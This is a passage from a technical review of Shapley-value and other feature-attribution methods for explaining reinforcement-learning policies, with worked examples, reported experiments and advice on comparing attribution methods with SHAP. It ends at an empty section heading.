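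SHAP gives the same conflicting answers. Suppose the two features are independent and uniformly distributed, with current values S₁ = 0.8 and S₂ = 0.5. The agent chooses a = 1, and its average action is 0. Its value estimate is 100·S₂ + |S₁|. In the outcome game, an agent that doesn't know S₁ chooses −1 and 1 equally often, so it earns 50 on average instead of 50.8.

| Output explained | SHAP value of S₁ | SHAP value of S₂ |
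|---|---|---|
| Action | 1 | 0 |
| Value estimate | 0.3 | 50 |
| Return, in the outcome game | 0.8 | 0 |

A method that scores features by their effect on Q would therefore disagree with SHAP applied to the policy even if both were computed exactly. One remedy is to explain the difference in Q between two actions. Here Q(s, 1) − Q(s, −1) = 2S₁, because the 100·S₂ term cancels.

Wang and colleagues recommend the action-based measure by default and the value-based one as a supplement, because the action-based measure can miss features that matter. In blackjack, the total of the player's hand is crucial to the choice between drawing and sticking. But adding or subtracting one point usually leaves the choice unchanged, so at most steps the hand gets an action-based importance of zero. SHAP is less prone to this problem because it replaces the hand with others from across the background data,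 including some for which the agent would choose differently.

### Do features that matter for the action matter for the return?

Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether SHAP values computed for an agent's actions indicate which observations it needs to perform well. They trained agents on six simulated control tasks. In one, the agent lands a spacecraft, and in the other five, it moves a robot forward by applying torques to its joints. Each agent controls between two and eight continuous actions at once.

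For each agent, they computed SHAP values at 1,000 states and averaged the absolute values for each feature and action. They divided each average by the standard deviation of that action, then averaged across actions to get one importance score per feature. Without absolute values, positive and negative contributions would tend to cancel. Beechey and colleagues prove that under the conditional rule, a feature's behaviour scores average exactly zero over the states the agent visits.

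Engelhardt and colleagues then ran the trained agent for 100 episodes per observation, with that observation fixed at its average value. If the features that matter more for the action also matter more for performance, fixing them should lower the return more, so importance and return should be negatively correlated.

| Task | Observations | Correlation between importance and return |
|---|---|---|
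| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| Hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

The two strongest correlations come from only eight features each, so they are not very precise. For the half-cheetah, importance accounts for only 28% of the variation in return, and many low-scoring features mattered more than higher-scoring ones.

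The hopper, a one-legged robot, lost most of its return when any one of its eleven observations was hidden. To test whether the task requires all eleven, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new agents that lacked one observation from the start. Most of these reached a return of around 3,000 or more, compared with 3,660 for the agent with all eleven, so the task does not require most of the observations that the original agent depended on. The exceptions were agents without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the foot's angular velocity.

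In recordings of episodes where hiding a low-scoring feature had ruined the return, the robot commonly fell over, or an observation left its permitted range and the simulator ended the episode. Engelhardt and colleagues suggest that SHAP may not handle interactions between features well, and that failures are more likely in unstable tasks. Instability could lead to these failures even if SHAP worked correctly, because the scores measure how far a feature moves the action, while the return depends on the consequences of a wrong action. A small error in torque has little effect on a swimmer, which cannot fall, but it can make a hopper fall and not recover.

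The test can also mislead, because fixing an observation at its average can create a state that never occurred in training. The drop in return may then partly reflect an unfamiliar input rather than missing information. The retrained hoppers did not have this problem, which may be one reason they did so much better.

Hiding one feature at a time also misses the effects of combinations. Features that had little effect on the return when hidden alone often caused a complete breakdown when hidden together. An average return can also conceal two very different results. Without the angle of its front tip, the swimmer had either very good or very bad episodes. It could still observe how fast the tip was turning, but this speed is zero at both ends of the swing, so it had to guess which side the tip was on.

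Engelhardt and colleagues note that an episode's return could itself be the payoff of the Shapley game, but they leave this for later work because it takes more computation. In a 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues define such a game, in which the agent lacks the hidden features in every state instead of just one. They compute it exactly for a small grid, where x contributes 1.43 to the return and y contributes 0.64.

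### Explaining a whole sequence of decisions

SHAP values computed at every step give a curve for each feature, but these curves are easy to misread. In the swimmer, the SHAP value of one velocity for one of the motors switches sharply from positive to negative. Engelhardt and colleagues explain that the motor's own action had reversed, though an observer might conclude that the velocity's role had changed. SHAP values sum to the action's difference from its average, so the value for a feature that contributes strongly to the action will change sign when the action does.

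Such curves still explain each action separately. To explain how a process reaches a goal, Kobialka, Pferscher and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based Explanations for Markov Decision Processes*, assign scores to the states it passes through. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an agent's task, with states, actions and probabilities for what follows each action. For a fixed policy, the importance of a state s for reaching a goal t is

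P(the process visits s before t, and reaches t) / P(the process reaches t).

Kobialka and colleagues define the importance of a state s as the share of successful runs that pass through s. This is not a Shapley value, because it involves no coalitions. If the policy is not fixed, they calculate the lowest and highest share over all policies that have some chance of reaching the goal. They define the importance of a path in the same way.

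The main example is a loan application. Every successful run passes through the final application stage, so both its bounds are 1. No successful run includes the state in which the applicant becomes angry, so both its bounds are 0. Among policies that begin by applying without a consultation, between 90% and 100% of successful runs start with an error-free application. In another example, an agent must fetch a key and pass through a door to cross a river of lava. Three grid cells are indispensable, the six lava cells must be avoided, and most of the rest are optional.

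A lower bound of 1 means that no policy in the model can reach the goal without visiting that state. A high score under a single policy means much less, because it reflects how often the policy chooses a state as well as how much that state helps. Suppose an agent takes route A 90% of the time and succeeds on half of those trips, and takes route B the other 10% and always succeeds. Route A has an importance of 0.45/0.55, or 0.82, although the agent would do better if it always took route B.

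Kobialka and colleagues tested the method on five case studies, including loan application records and Spotify listening sessions. The models had up to about 10,000 states. For one set of loan records, the calculation over all policies hit its one-hour limit in 66 of 258 problems. When they considered only policies with the best possible chance of reaching the goal, a simpler calculation solved each of the 258 in about a tenth of a second or less. They leave agents with neural-network policies to future work.

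We can also ask how one past action in a sequence affected the final result. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2025) starts from what happened and uses a structural causal model to work out what would have happened if one agent had acted differently at one step. The difference in outcome is the action's total counterfactual effect. In the paper's simulated sepsis case, an AI and a clinician treat a patient together, and the treatment fails. The counterfactual changes whether the clinician overrides the AI at step 10, which changes the treatment the patient receives.

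An action like this affects the patient both directly and through what the AI and the clinician do afterwards. Triantafyllou and colleagues split the total effect into one part that passes through the agents' later actions and another that passes through changes in the state. They divide the first part among the agents using the Shapley value, with agents as the players instead of features. A coalition's payoff is the effect that passes through its members' responses. Suppose the AI's later responses alone would raise the chance of recovery by 0.2, the clinician's alone would not change it, and the two together would raise it by 0.3. The AI then gets (0.2 + 0.3)/2 = 0.25 and the clinician gets (0 + 0.1)/2 = 0.05.

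For the second part, they score each state variable by how informative it is about the counterfactual outcomes. Both sets of scores have a causal meaning that SHAP values of a policy lack, because the payoff is a counterfactual effect on the outcome. Computing the scores also requires a causal model of the patient and of both agents.

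## How is another attribution method checked against SHAP?

To check an attribution method against SHAP, a researcher takes a trained policy and a sample of states, scores the features of each state with both methods, and measures how similar the scores are.

1. Fix the output to explain, the SHAP version and the background data.
2. Estimate the SHAP values with more and more samples until they stop changing.
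3. Put the two sets of scores on one scale.
4. Choose the measures of agreement before seeing the results.
5. Compare the agreement with the level that random scores reach, and with the level that SHAP reaches against a second run of itself.

Both methods must explain the same output. *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* (Green and Sheppard, 2024) studies trees that imitate an agent's Q-values. A researcher should compare attributions from such a tree with SHAP values of Q, not of the policy. If an agent controls several continuous actions, each action has its own set of SHAP values, and averaging them before the comparison can hide a disagreement about one action.

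### Estimating the SHAP values

Exact enumeration computes the payoff of every coalition and applies Shapley's formula. A state with n features has 2ⁿ coalitions. The swimming robot that Engelhardt and colleagues trained has eight observations, which gives 256 coalitions, and their ant has 27, which gives about 134 million. Under the marginal rule with 100 background states, the policy runs about 100 times per coalition. Explaining one state therefore takes about 25,600 runs for the swimmer, which a computer can handle easily, and over 13 billion for the ant.

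Kernel SHAP looks for scores such that the scores of each coalition's members add up, as nearly as possible, to the coalition's payoff minus the base value. It weights the squared error for a coalition of s features by

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) · s · (n − s) ],

where C(n, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. It also requires all n scores to add up to the actual output minus the base value. If the regression includes every coalition, the solution is exactly the Shapley values. For the braking agent, the near obstacle alone adds 1/4 to the payoff and the high speed alone adds 1/4, but the two scores must total 3/4. The squared error is smallest when the features share the missing 1/4 equally, which gives 3/8 each, as before.

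The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions, which show what a feature does alone and what it adds to all the others. With eight features, the regression includes 254 coalitions, and the 16 with one or seven members have 44% of the total weight. For larger states, Kernel SHAP uses only a sample of coalitions, so its results vary from run to run.

TreeSHAP computes exact SHAP values for decision trees, in time that does not grow exponentially with the number of features. It can be used on a policy network by training a tree to imitate the network. *Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents In The Atari Domain* (2021) does this for an agent that plays Atari video games. The resulting scores are exact for the tree but only approximate for the agent. The policy's output is the tree's output plus an imitation error, and SHAP values are linear, so the policy's SHAP values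 are the tree's SHAP values plus those of the imitation error. *SurrogateSHAP* (2026), which divides credit among the contributors to an image generator, describes a recent method that uses this sum by computing the tree's part exactly and estimating the rest by random sampling.

A learned approximator does most of its computation during training. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, train two networks. The first receives a state with some features masked and predicts the policy's output for the full state. It can't distinguish between states that match on the visible features, so its best prediction is the policy's average output over those states, which is the payoff under the conditional rule. The second network predicts all the SHAP values of a state at once. It is trained to minimise Kernel SHAP's weighted error over many states,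 and a final correction divides any shortfall in the total equally among the features.

Beechey and Şimşek tested this on a version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, small enough to compute exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01 for the behaviour payoffs, the outcome payoffs and the outcome SHAP values. Errors in the first network made the second less accurate. Beechey and Şimşek then replaced the first network with the policy's output at one matching state, drawn at random at each training step. The noise averaged out, and this version was as accurate as training on exact payoffs and halved the total training time.

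A mean squared error of 0.01 means a typical error of 0.1. For action probabilities, that is more than a quarter of the braking agent's 3/8, and it could easily reverse the ranking of two features. The evidence from larger games is weaker. In versions of Mastermind with 24, 30 and 36 features, the second network converged after 710,000 to 780,000 updates, so the number of updates hardly grew with the number of features. But exact values are infeasible to compute for these games, and Beechey and Şimşek note that convergence only shows that the second network fits the first network's payoffs. Anyone who uses such a network as a reference should compare it with a long sampling run at a few states.

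The networks also have to match the policy under study. Beechey and Şimşek trained them alongside an agent that was still learning. With one or two network updates per policy update, the errors rose sharply as the agent improved, but with ten or fifty they stayed fairly low.

### How much background data is enough?

Engelhardt and colleagues measured how the size of the background sample affects Kernel SHAP. They recorded ten episodes of each trained agent, which gave about 10,000 states for the walking and swimming robots and 1,700 for the lunar lander. They reduced this pool to between 1 and 100 states, either by random sampling or by k-means clustering, which groups similar states and keeps the average of each group. They computed SHAP values for 1,000 other states and compared them with values based on 1,000 background states. They repeated each run five times.

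The error fell steadily with the number of background states. Their fitted curves give the following typical errors, in standard deviations of the action.

| Task | 10 sampled states | 10 cluster centres | 100 sampled states | 100 cluster centres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Swimmer | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Hopper | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Walker | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
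| Half-cheetah | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Ant | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Clustering was more accurate in every task and took at most tens of seconds, while computing the SHAP values could take hours. Engelhardt and colleagues were surprised that so few states were enough for agents with up to 27 observations. We should expect this with random sampling, because marginal SHAP averages baseline SHAP values over the background states, and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size, however many features each state has. The fitted curves for random sampling follow this rule closely.

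They consider a background sample adequate if the error is well below the standard deviation of the SHAP values, and a sample of five states met this standard. Comparing rankings requires a smaller error, because on the same scale even the strongest feature has an average importance of only around 0.5, and many features differ by much less than 0.15, the hopper's error with ten sampled states. For this purpose, 100 cluster centres seem a safer choice than five.

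When features are binary, clustering can produce a centre that isn't a possible state. For example, if a cluster contains one state with a near obstacle and a low speed, and another with a far obstacle and a high speed, its centre has an obstacle that is half near. Randomly sampled states don't have this problem.

A larger background sample also doesn't fix an unsuitable pool. In these experiments, both the small samples and the reference came from the trained agent's episodes, so the errors don't show what would happen with a different pool. For example, a ship might dock itself within 800 steps and then stay at the quay until step 2,500. If the background data include the whole episode, the ship is docked in 68% of the states, and SHAP mostly explains how the current action differs from that of a docked ship.

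### Measures of agreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists about conflicting explanations. Twenty-two said they almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Krishna and colleagues devised numerical measures of the kinds of disagreement the interviewees described and applied them to six methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, on four datasets. They found that the methods often disagreed.

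Five measures cover most of what researchers want to know.

- Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features, by absolute score, that the two methods have in common.
- Sign agreement is the share of features to which both methods give the same sign. Krishna and colleagues use a stricter version, in which a feature counts only if it's also in both top-k lists.
- Spearman correlation is the correlation between the two rankings. Without ties it equals 1 − 6Σd²/[n(n² − 1)], where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks.
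- Kendall correlation takes every pair of features, subtracts the number of pairs that the methods put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, and divides by the number of pairs.
- Euclidean distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores.

Suppose that SHAP gives four features the scores 0.50, −0.30, 0.10 and 0.02. Four other methods, with rankings by absolute score, compare as follows.

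| Method | Scores | Top-2 overlap | Sign agreement | Spearman | Kendall | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 | 100% | 75% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| B | 5, −3, 1, 0.2 | 100% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 5.33 |
| C | 0.30, −0.50, 0.10, 0.02 | 100% | 100% | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| D | 0.50, −0.30, 0.02, 0.10 | 100% | 100% | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.11 |

Method A gets the direction of the second feature's effect wrong, which neither the top-2 overlap nor the rank correlations detect. Methods C and D have the same rank correlations, although C ranks the wrong feature first and D only swaps two features that hardly matter. Top-2 overlap is perfect for all four methods, even C, because it ignores order within the top two. It is also too sensitive at the cutoff, where a feature that drops narrowly from second place to third counts as a complete miss.

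Spearman correlation gives large displacements more weight than Kendall correlation does, because it squares the differences in rank. If a method moves SHAP's top feature from first to last among four features and leaves the other three in order, Kendall is 0 but Spearman is −0.2. Both need a rule for ties, which are common when a method gives many features a score of zero.

Sign agreement gives a feature with a score of 0.001 as much weight as the feature with the largest score, although estimation error could flip the sign of such a small score. Euclidean distance, by contrast, depends mostly on the largest scores. It also depends on units, so B, which is SHAP multiplied by ten, has the largest distance. An explanation that gives every feature a score of zero would have a distance of 0.59, slightly smaller than A's.

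Dividing each method's scores by the sum of their absolute values removes the difference in scale between B and SHAP. This is usually necessary when one method reports changes in probability and the other reports slopes. It also discards the overall size of the effects, so a state in which the features barely affect the action looks the same as one in which they change it completely.

Comparing average scores can hide disagreement about individual states. Suppose SHAP gives two features the scores (1, 0) in one state and (0, 1) in another, and a second method gives (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both methods average (1/2, 1/2) over the two states, although the second method is wrong about both decisions. A method meant to explain single actions should therefore be compared with SHAP in each state, and any averaging should be over the resulting measures of agreement.

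### What would chance produce?

Two random top-k lists drawn from n features share k/n of their items on average, which is 50% for the top four of eight features. Random lists match on at least three of the four in 17 out of 70 cases, or 24%, so an overlap of 75% in a single state is weak evidence that the two methods agree.

Top-k lists overlap more by chance when there are few features. One of the datasets in the study by Krishna and colleagues describes criminal defendants by seven features. Any two top-five lists from that dataset must share at least three features, and random ones share 71% on average. Chance overlap also rises with the list length k and reaches 100% when k equals the number of features n, so a researcher who chooses k after seeing the results can get almost any figure.

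Rank correlations are easier to interpret because the correlation between two random rankings averages zero. But it varies widely, and with eight features its standard deviation is 0.38 for Spearman and 0.29 for Kendall. Sign agreement has a chance level of 50% only if positive and negative scores are equally common. If each method gives 80% positive scores, independently of the other, they agree on 68% of signs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

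Averaging over many states reduces the effect of luck, but an agent's consecutive states are similar, so a thousand states from ten episodes provide much less evidence than a thousand unrelated ones. A simple remedy is to shuffle the feature names in one method's scores, using the same shuffle for all states, and recompute the agreement. Repeating this many times shows how much agreement the method would reach if its scores were matched to features at random.

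Even a method that exceeds this level may not explain individual decisions. In many tasks, a few features dominate in nearly every state, so a fixed ranking of features by average importance would agree well with SHAP even though it doesn't depend on the current state. A new method should agree with SHAP more closely than such a ranking does.

Running SHAP again with a new background sample and, where it samples coalitions, a new random seed sets the upper end of the scale for agreement. If two runs share 85% of their top-four features, a method that also shares 85% with SHAP has done about as well as this check can detect. Low agreement between the runs usually means SHAP needs more samples, but it can also mean that several features have almost equal scores, in which case their order isn't worth comparing.

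### The docking agent

For example, *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2021) explains an agent that steers a simulated vessel to its berth in Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. The state has nine features: the distance to the berth in two directions, the error in heading, three velocities, the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle, and whether the vessel has hit anything. The policy network sets the force and angle of each of the two rear thrusters and the force of a third at the front, for five outputs in total.

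Gjærum and colleagues wanted explanations while the ship was moving and considered SHAP too slow, so they trained a linear model tree to imitate the network that steers the ship. The tree runs beside the network and supplies the explanations. It compares one feature at a time with a threshold until it reaches an end point, called a leaf. Each leaf has a linear formula for each output, fitted by regression to the network's actions in the states that reach that leaf. Saulières lists 34 works that likewise train an interpretable copy of a policy, half of them using decision trees.

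The first tree had 681 leaves, at depths of 5 to 15. In *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees*, Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues (2021) later made the trees smaller and more accurate by fixing the order in which features are tested, with position and heading first, then the nearest obstacle, then the velocities. The errors below are average absolute differences between the tree's output and the network's, as a share of each output's full range. The first row comes from a different set of test episodes than the others.

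| Leaves | Order of features | Error, from the best to the worst output |
|---|---|---|
| 681 | Free | 7.6% to 9.3% |
| 467 | Free | 3.8% to 7.8% |
| 100 | Fixed | 1.8% to 2.7% |
| 312 | Fixed | 1.3% to 2.2% |

When the 681-leaf tree steered the ship in place of the network, it hit an obstacle about 3% more often. Gjærum's doctoral thesis, *Machine learning in robotics*, states that the explanations' validity depends on how similar the tree is to the network. But a small error in the actions doesn't guarantee correct attributions, because formulas that fit the network's actions equally well can give very different scores when features are closely related, as with the copied feature. Position, velocity and distance to obstacles may be closely related within one leaf.

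Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge another difficulty with the five outputs. When a thruster's force is zero, its angle has no effect on the ship, but a comparison with SHAP that weights every output equally would still count a disagreement about that angle. Comparing attributions for the total force on the ship would avoid this.

Neither of these docking papers compares the tree's scores with SHAP values. *Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) applies Kernel SHAP, LIME and linear model trees to a docking agent. Its abstract mentions a discussion of the methods' properties and suitability but gives no figure for agreement. A later paper, *Model tree methods for explaining deep reinforcement learning agents* (2023), compares ways of building the trees, and its abstract doesn't mention SHAP.

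Two master's theses from the same university describe agreement with SHAP in words. *Explainable AI for path following with Model Trees* (2020) finds that a tree's contributions "appear comparable" to SHAP's for an agent that follows a path. *Causal Episode Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2023) checks parts of a cause-and-effect explanation against SHAP and concludes that the two "usually agree". These descriptions can't be compared with a chance level. Two lists that share three of their four features might well count as usually agreeing, but when there are eight features to choose from, about a quarter of random pairs of lists share at least three.

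### When an exact copy disagrees with SHAP

The docking trees would disagree with SHAP even if they imitated the network perfectly, because they define a feature's contribution differently. In the leaf that the current state reaches, let w be a feature's coefficient and x its value. The feature's score is

wx / (the sum of |wx| over all features).

For a linear model, SHAP subtracts each feature's background mean from its value, but this formula doesn't. Suppose a policy computes y = 2x₁ + x₂, and the tree has recovered it exactly in a single leaf. The current state is (1, 3) and the background means are (0, 3).

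| Feature | Coefficient × value | Tree's score | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2/5 | 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 |
| x₂ | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3/5 | 1 × (3 − 3) = 0 |

The tree ranks x₂ first and SHAP ranks x₁ first. The top-1 overlap is zero and the rank correlation is −1, the lowest possible values, even though both methods describe the same function without error.

The tree's scores also depend on where a feature's zero point is set. If we measure x₂ as a deviation from 3, its current value becomes 0 and the leaf's constant rises by 3. The policy computes the same output, but the tree's scores change from 2/5 and 3/5 to 1 and 0, while the SHAP values stay at 2 and 0. Coefficient times value is a reasonable measure when zero is a natural point of comparison. For a linear model, it equals the SHAP value with an all-zero baseline.

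Several of the ship's features do have a natural zero, since they measure how far it is from its berth. When the ship arrives, its distances from the berth, heading error and velocities are all close to zero, so their scores tend to be small whatever their coefficients. That leaves mainly the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle with larger scores, and the first docking paper reports that the tree gives these two features the most importance at the berth.

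Gjærum and colleagues defend this result by arguing that the obstacle features and the rate of turn change most at the berth, while the distances to it are nearly constant. They add that the network is one-to-one, so the changing features must cause the changes in the actions. But a continuous function from nine inputs to five outputs can't be one-to-one, and a feature can change without affecting the action. The argument is partly right, because constant inputs can't explain why a deterministic network's output changes from one step to the next. However, SHAP with background data from the whole approach instead explains why the action at the berth differs from the average action. The distances could then get large scores because they have fallen to zero.

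The tree's formula also ignores the tests on the way to the leaf. A tree can represent the braking agent exactly with two tests, one for a near obstacle and one for a high speed, and a constant in each leaf. All the coefficients are then zero, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no scores, whereas SHAP gives 3/8 to each feature. The docking papers acknowledge that the scores ignore the tests and that a leaf with a constant output has no explanation.

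Subtracting the means inside each leaf would fix the linear example but not the general case, because when SHAP replaces a feature's value, the state may move to another leaf with a different formula. It is better to compute SHAP values for both the tree and the network, using the same background data. Nine features give only 512 coalitions, so exact enumeration is practical for both. *ReShap* (2026) already has most of what this requires, since it computes SHAP values for the policy itself and fits a decision tree and two regression models to the states the agent visits.

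The tree's own scores can differ from its SHAP values because the two methods define a contribution differently. If the tree's SHAP values also differ from the network's, the cause is imperfect imitation. This second difference may be larger than you would expect from a 2% error in the actions, because marginal SHAP also evaluates both models on artificial combinations of features that were not in the tree's training data. In the 2x₁ + x₂ example, the tree and the policy both have SHAP values of (2, 0), so the whole disagreement comes from the scoring formula, and a more accurate tree could not reduce it.

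## If features cause one another, does SHAP still measure their effect on the action?

The downhill road that made a car go fast and then brake could get no SHAP value, because the slope was not an input to the policy. Suppose the policy now does observe it. Let X₁ be the slope and X₂ the speed, both measured from their averages, and let the action be a braking force, also measured from its average:

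X₂ = 2X₁ + noise

action = X₁ + 3X₂

The noise averages zero and is independent of the slope. The car is in state (1, 2), so its speed is exactly the expected speed for that slope, and the action is 1 + 3 × 2 = 7.

The slope affects the braking both directly and through the speed. Its direct effect is 1, the change in the action when the slope goes from 0 to 1 and the speed stays the same. Its indirect effect is 3 × 2 = 6, because the same change in slope raises the speed by 2. The total effect is E[action | do(X₁ = 1)] − E[action | do(X₁ = 0)] = 7. The speed causes no other feature, so its direct and total effects are both 6.

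The two total effects add up to 13, but the action is only 7 above its average. The 6 units that pass from the slope through the speed count towards both totals. SHAP values must add up to 7, so no version of SHAP can give both features their total effects. The versions differ in how they divide those 6 units.

### Causal Shapley values

Marginal SHAP gives the slope 1 and the speed 6. Since the policy is linear, these are the direct effects relative to the mean. Heskes, Sijben and colleagues object in *Causal Shapley Values* that such scores ignore root causes that work mainly through other features, such as genetic markers. They define the payoff of a coalition S as

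v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)].

Janzing and colleagues used the same expression for overwriting inputs in the computer. Here the intervention changes the feature in the world, so everything the feature causes changes too. The software works through the features in causal order, setting each known feature to its current value and drawing each missing one from its distribution given its direct causes. Setting the slope therefore changes the distribution of the speed, but setting the speed doesn't change the distribution of the slope.

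| Known features | Marginal payoff | Conditional payoff | Causal payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Speed | 6 | 6.8 | 6 |
| Both | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The conditional column assumes that the slope and the noise are normal with variance 1, so the expected slope given a speed of 2 is 0.8. Averaging over the two orders gives (1, 6) for marginal SHAP, (3.6, 3.4) for conditional SHAP and (4, 3) for causal Shapley values.

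The slope's causal Shapley value is 4, which is less than its total effect of 7, because the Shapley value averages over the orders in which the features can be set. In half of the orders, the speed is set before the slope, which blocks the slope's indirect effect, so the slope adds only 1. The average of 7 and 1 is 4. No single intervention that moves the slope from its mean to its current value changes the action by 4.

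Heskes and colleagues also split each marginal contribution into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change when the feature takes its current value and the missing features keep their old distribution. The indirect part is the further change when the distribution of the missing features shifts in response to that value. The slope's 4 is 1 direct plus 3 indirect. The speed's 3 is all direct, but it is only half of the speed's direct effect, because when the slope is known first, the expected speed is already 2 and learning the speed adds nothing.

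With two features, causal Shapley values rank the features in the same order as their total effects, as long as the ranking uses signed values rather than magnitudes. In any two-player game, the Shapley values differ by v({1}) − v({2}), which here is the difference between the total effects (4 − 3 = 7 − 6). A third feature can break this agreement. For example, if a near obstacle, independent of slope and speed, adds 5 to the braking, its total effect and its causal Shapley value are both 5. It then ranks last by total effect, behind 7 and 6, but first by causal Shapley value, ahead of 4 and 3.

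Heskes and colleagues trained a model to predict daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. from the long-term trend, the season and the weather. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 °C, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal SHAP gave almost the same explanation for both days, based mainly on the temperature. Causal Shapley values also attributed importance to the season, which distinguished a cool day in October from a mild one in December. Heskes and colleagues use psychological theory to argue that people would prefer the second explanation, and leave user studies to later work.

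Causal and conditional SHAP sometimes give the same values. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) considers a chain in which X influences M and M determines Y. When the model predicts Y from X and M, both rules give each feature 0.25. When it predicts M from X and Y, the downstream feature Y gets 0.19 under the conditional rule and 0.125 under the causal one, because observing Y provides information about X, but setting Y does not change X. The two rules would also agree for the car if the policy were 3X₂. Both would give (3, 3), since the action would not depend on what one could infer about the slope from the speed.

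### Asymmetric Shapley values

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the Shapley formula but drop the symmetry axiom, so they can weight the orders unequally. Their "distal" version counts only orders that put known causes before their effects. For the car this leaves one order, slope then speed, and the scores are (7, 0). The slope gets its total effect, and the speed gets only the part of the action that the slope does not predict. In state (1, 5), where the car is 3 faster than the slope explains, the scores would be (7, 9).

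Their "proximate" version puts effects before causes. It uses the conditional payoff, so it gives the slope 0.2 and the speed 6.8. Frye and colleagues apply a variant of it to simulated university admissions, where gender influences the choice of department and some departments are more competitive. The variant treats the department as known first, so gender scores zero if it affects admission only through the choice of department. In a second dataset, unrecorded referrals also favour men, so gender gets a non-zero score.

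The order of the features can change their attributions a good deal. For a network trained on the census income task described earlier, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, native country and race ahead of the other eight features. Averaged over the data, sex had a fairly small conditional SHAP value but the largest asymmetric Shapley value, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. In recordings of brain activity with 178 time steps, ordering by time concentrated the credit in the first 25 or so. Attributions for an agent that observes its own recent history could show the same pattern, with the oldest observations getting most of the credit just because they come first.

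Heskes and colleagues point out a drawback of dropping symmetry: adding a causal link of zero strength can change the scores. In the original braking agent, the two features are independent and score 3/8 each. If the obstacle is placed before the speed in the causal order, the asymmetric scores become 1/4 for the obstacle and 1/2 for the speed, although neither the traffic nor the policy has changed. Causal Shapley values stay at 3/8, because setting one of two independent features does not change the other.

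*Causal Integrated Gradients* (Michiels, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives (7, 0) for the car without using coalitions. Ordinary integrated gradients moves in a straight line from a baseline state to the current one and adds up the output's response to each feature. The causal version credits a feature's causes with the part of its change that they explain. The slope explains all of the speed's change, so the speed gets no credit.

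Michiels and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 100 to 1,000 features and known causal equations. For each feature, they computed the effect of setting it to its current value instead of the baseline, given the root features, which have no causes. Their method ranked the effects of the root features almost perfectly, with causal Shapley values close behind. Conditional SHAP and ordinary integrated gradients did much worse. The Shapley methods used only 10 sampled orders and 50 background states, and fewer still on the largest problems, so some of their error is probably sampling noise. Root features are also the easiest case for a method that moves credit upstream. Michiels and colleagues' method still did best over all features, but they acknowledge that it may underrate features in the middle of a causal chain. It underrates the car's speed in this way, giving it a score of 0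 despite a total effect of 6.

### Changing one feature and letting the others respond

In symbols, the score that Wang and colleagues compute from a small change δ in a feature is

wᵢ = | A(Sᵢ = sᵢ + δ) − a | / δ,

where a is the action the agent took and A(Sᵢ = sᵢ + δ) is the action it would have taken if feature i had been higher by δ. The calculation keeps the noise recovered from the current state and also updates the features that i influences. In practice they average the results for positive and negative δ.

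For the car, raising the slope by δ raises the speed by 2δ and the action by 7δ, so the slope scores 7 and the speed scores 3. Wang and colleagues compare their scores with saliency, which changes one input while holding the others fixed and gives the slope 1 and the speed 3. They classify both SHAP and saliency as associational methods, but they report no comparison with SHAP.

A toy policy in their paper shows how much direct and total effects can differ. The action is S₁ − 2S₂² + 3S₃ plus noise, and S₂ is 2S₁ plus noise. With S₁ = 0.5 and S₂ = 0.86, raising S₁ slightly increases the action directly at a rate of 1, but the resulting rise in S₂ lowers it at a rate of 6.88, for a total effect of −5.88. Saliency gets the size of this effect wrong and, if we keep signs, the direction too. The formula for wᵢ drops the sign, so it does not show that raising S₁ lowers the action. Their method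 also scores an observed variable that influences S₃ but is not an input to the policy, which neither saliency nor SHAP over the inputs can do.

This method recovers the noise, whereas causal Shapley values draw new noise for every missing feature. Suppose the car brakes only when its speed, X₂, exceeds 4, and its state is (1, 5), so the noise is 3. With an average slope, the same noise would give a speed of 3 and the car would not brake. Yet the causal Shapley value of the slope is slightly negative, at about −0.007, because the speed exceeds 4 in 3.7% of cases across all roads but in only 2.3% when the slope is set to 1, where speeds cluster around 2. The Shapley value averages over other possible noise values, whereas the counterfactual keeps the noise this car had on this road. Wang and colleagues' scores detect the slope's effect here only if δ is large enough to bring the speed down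 to 4.

#### Irrigation and collision avoidance

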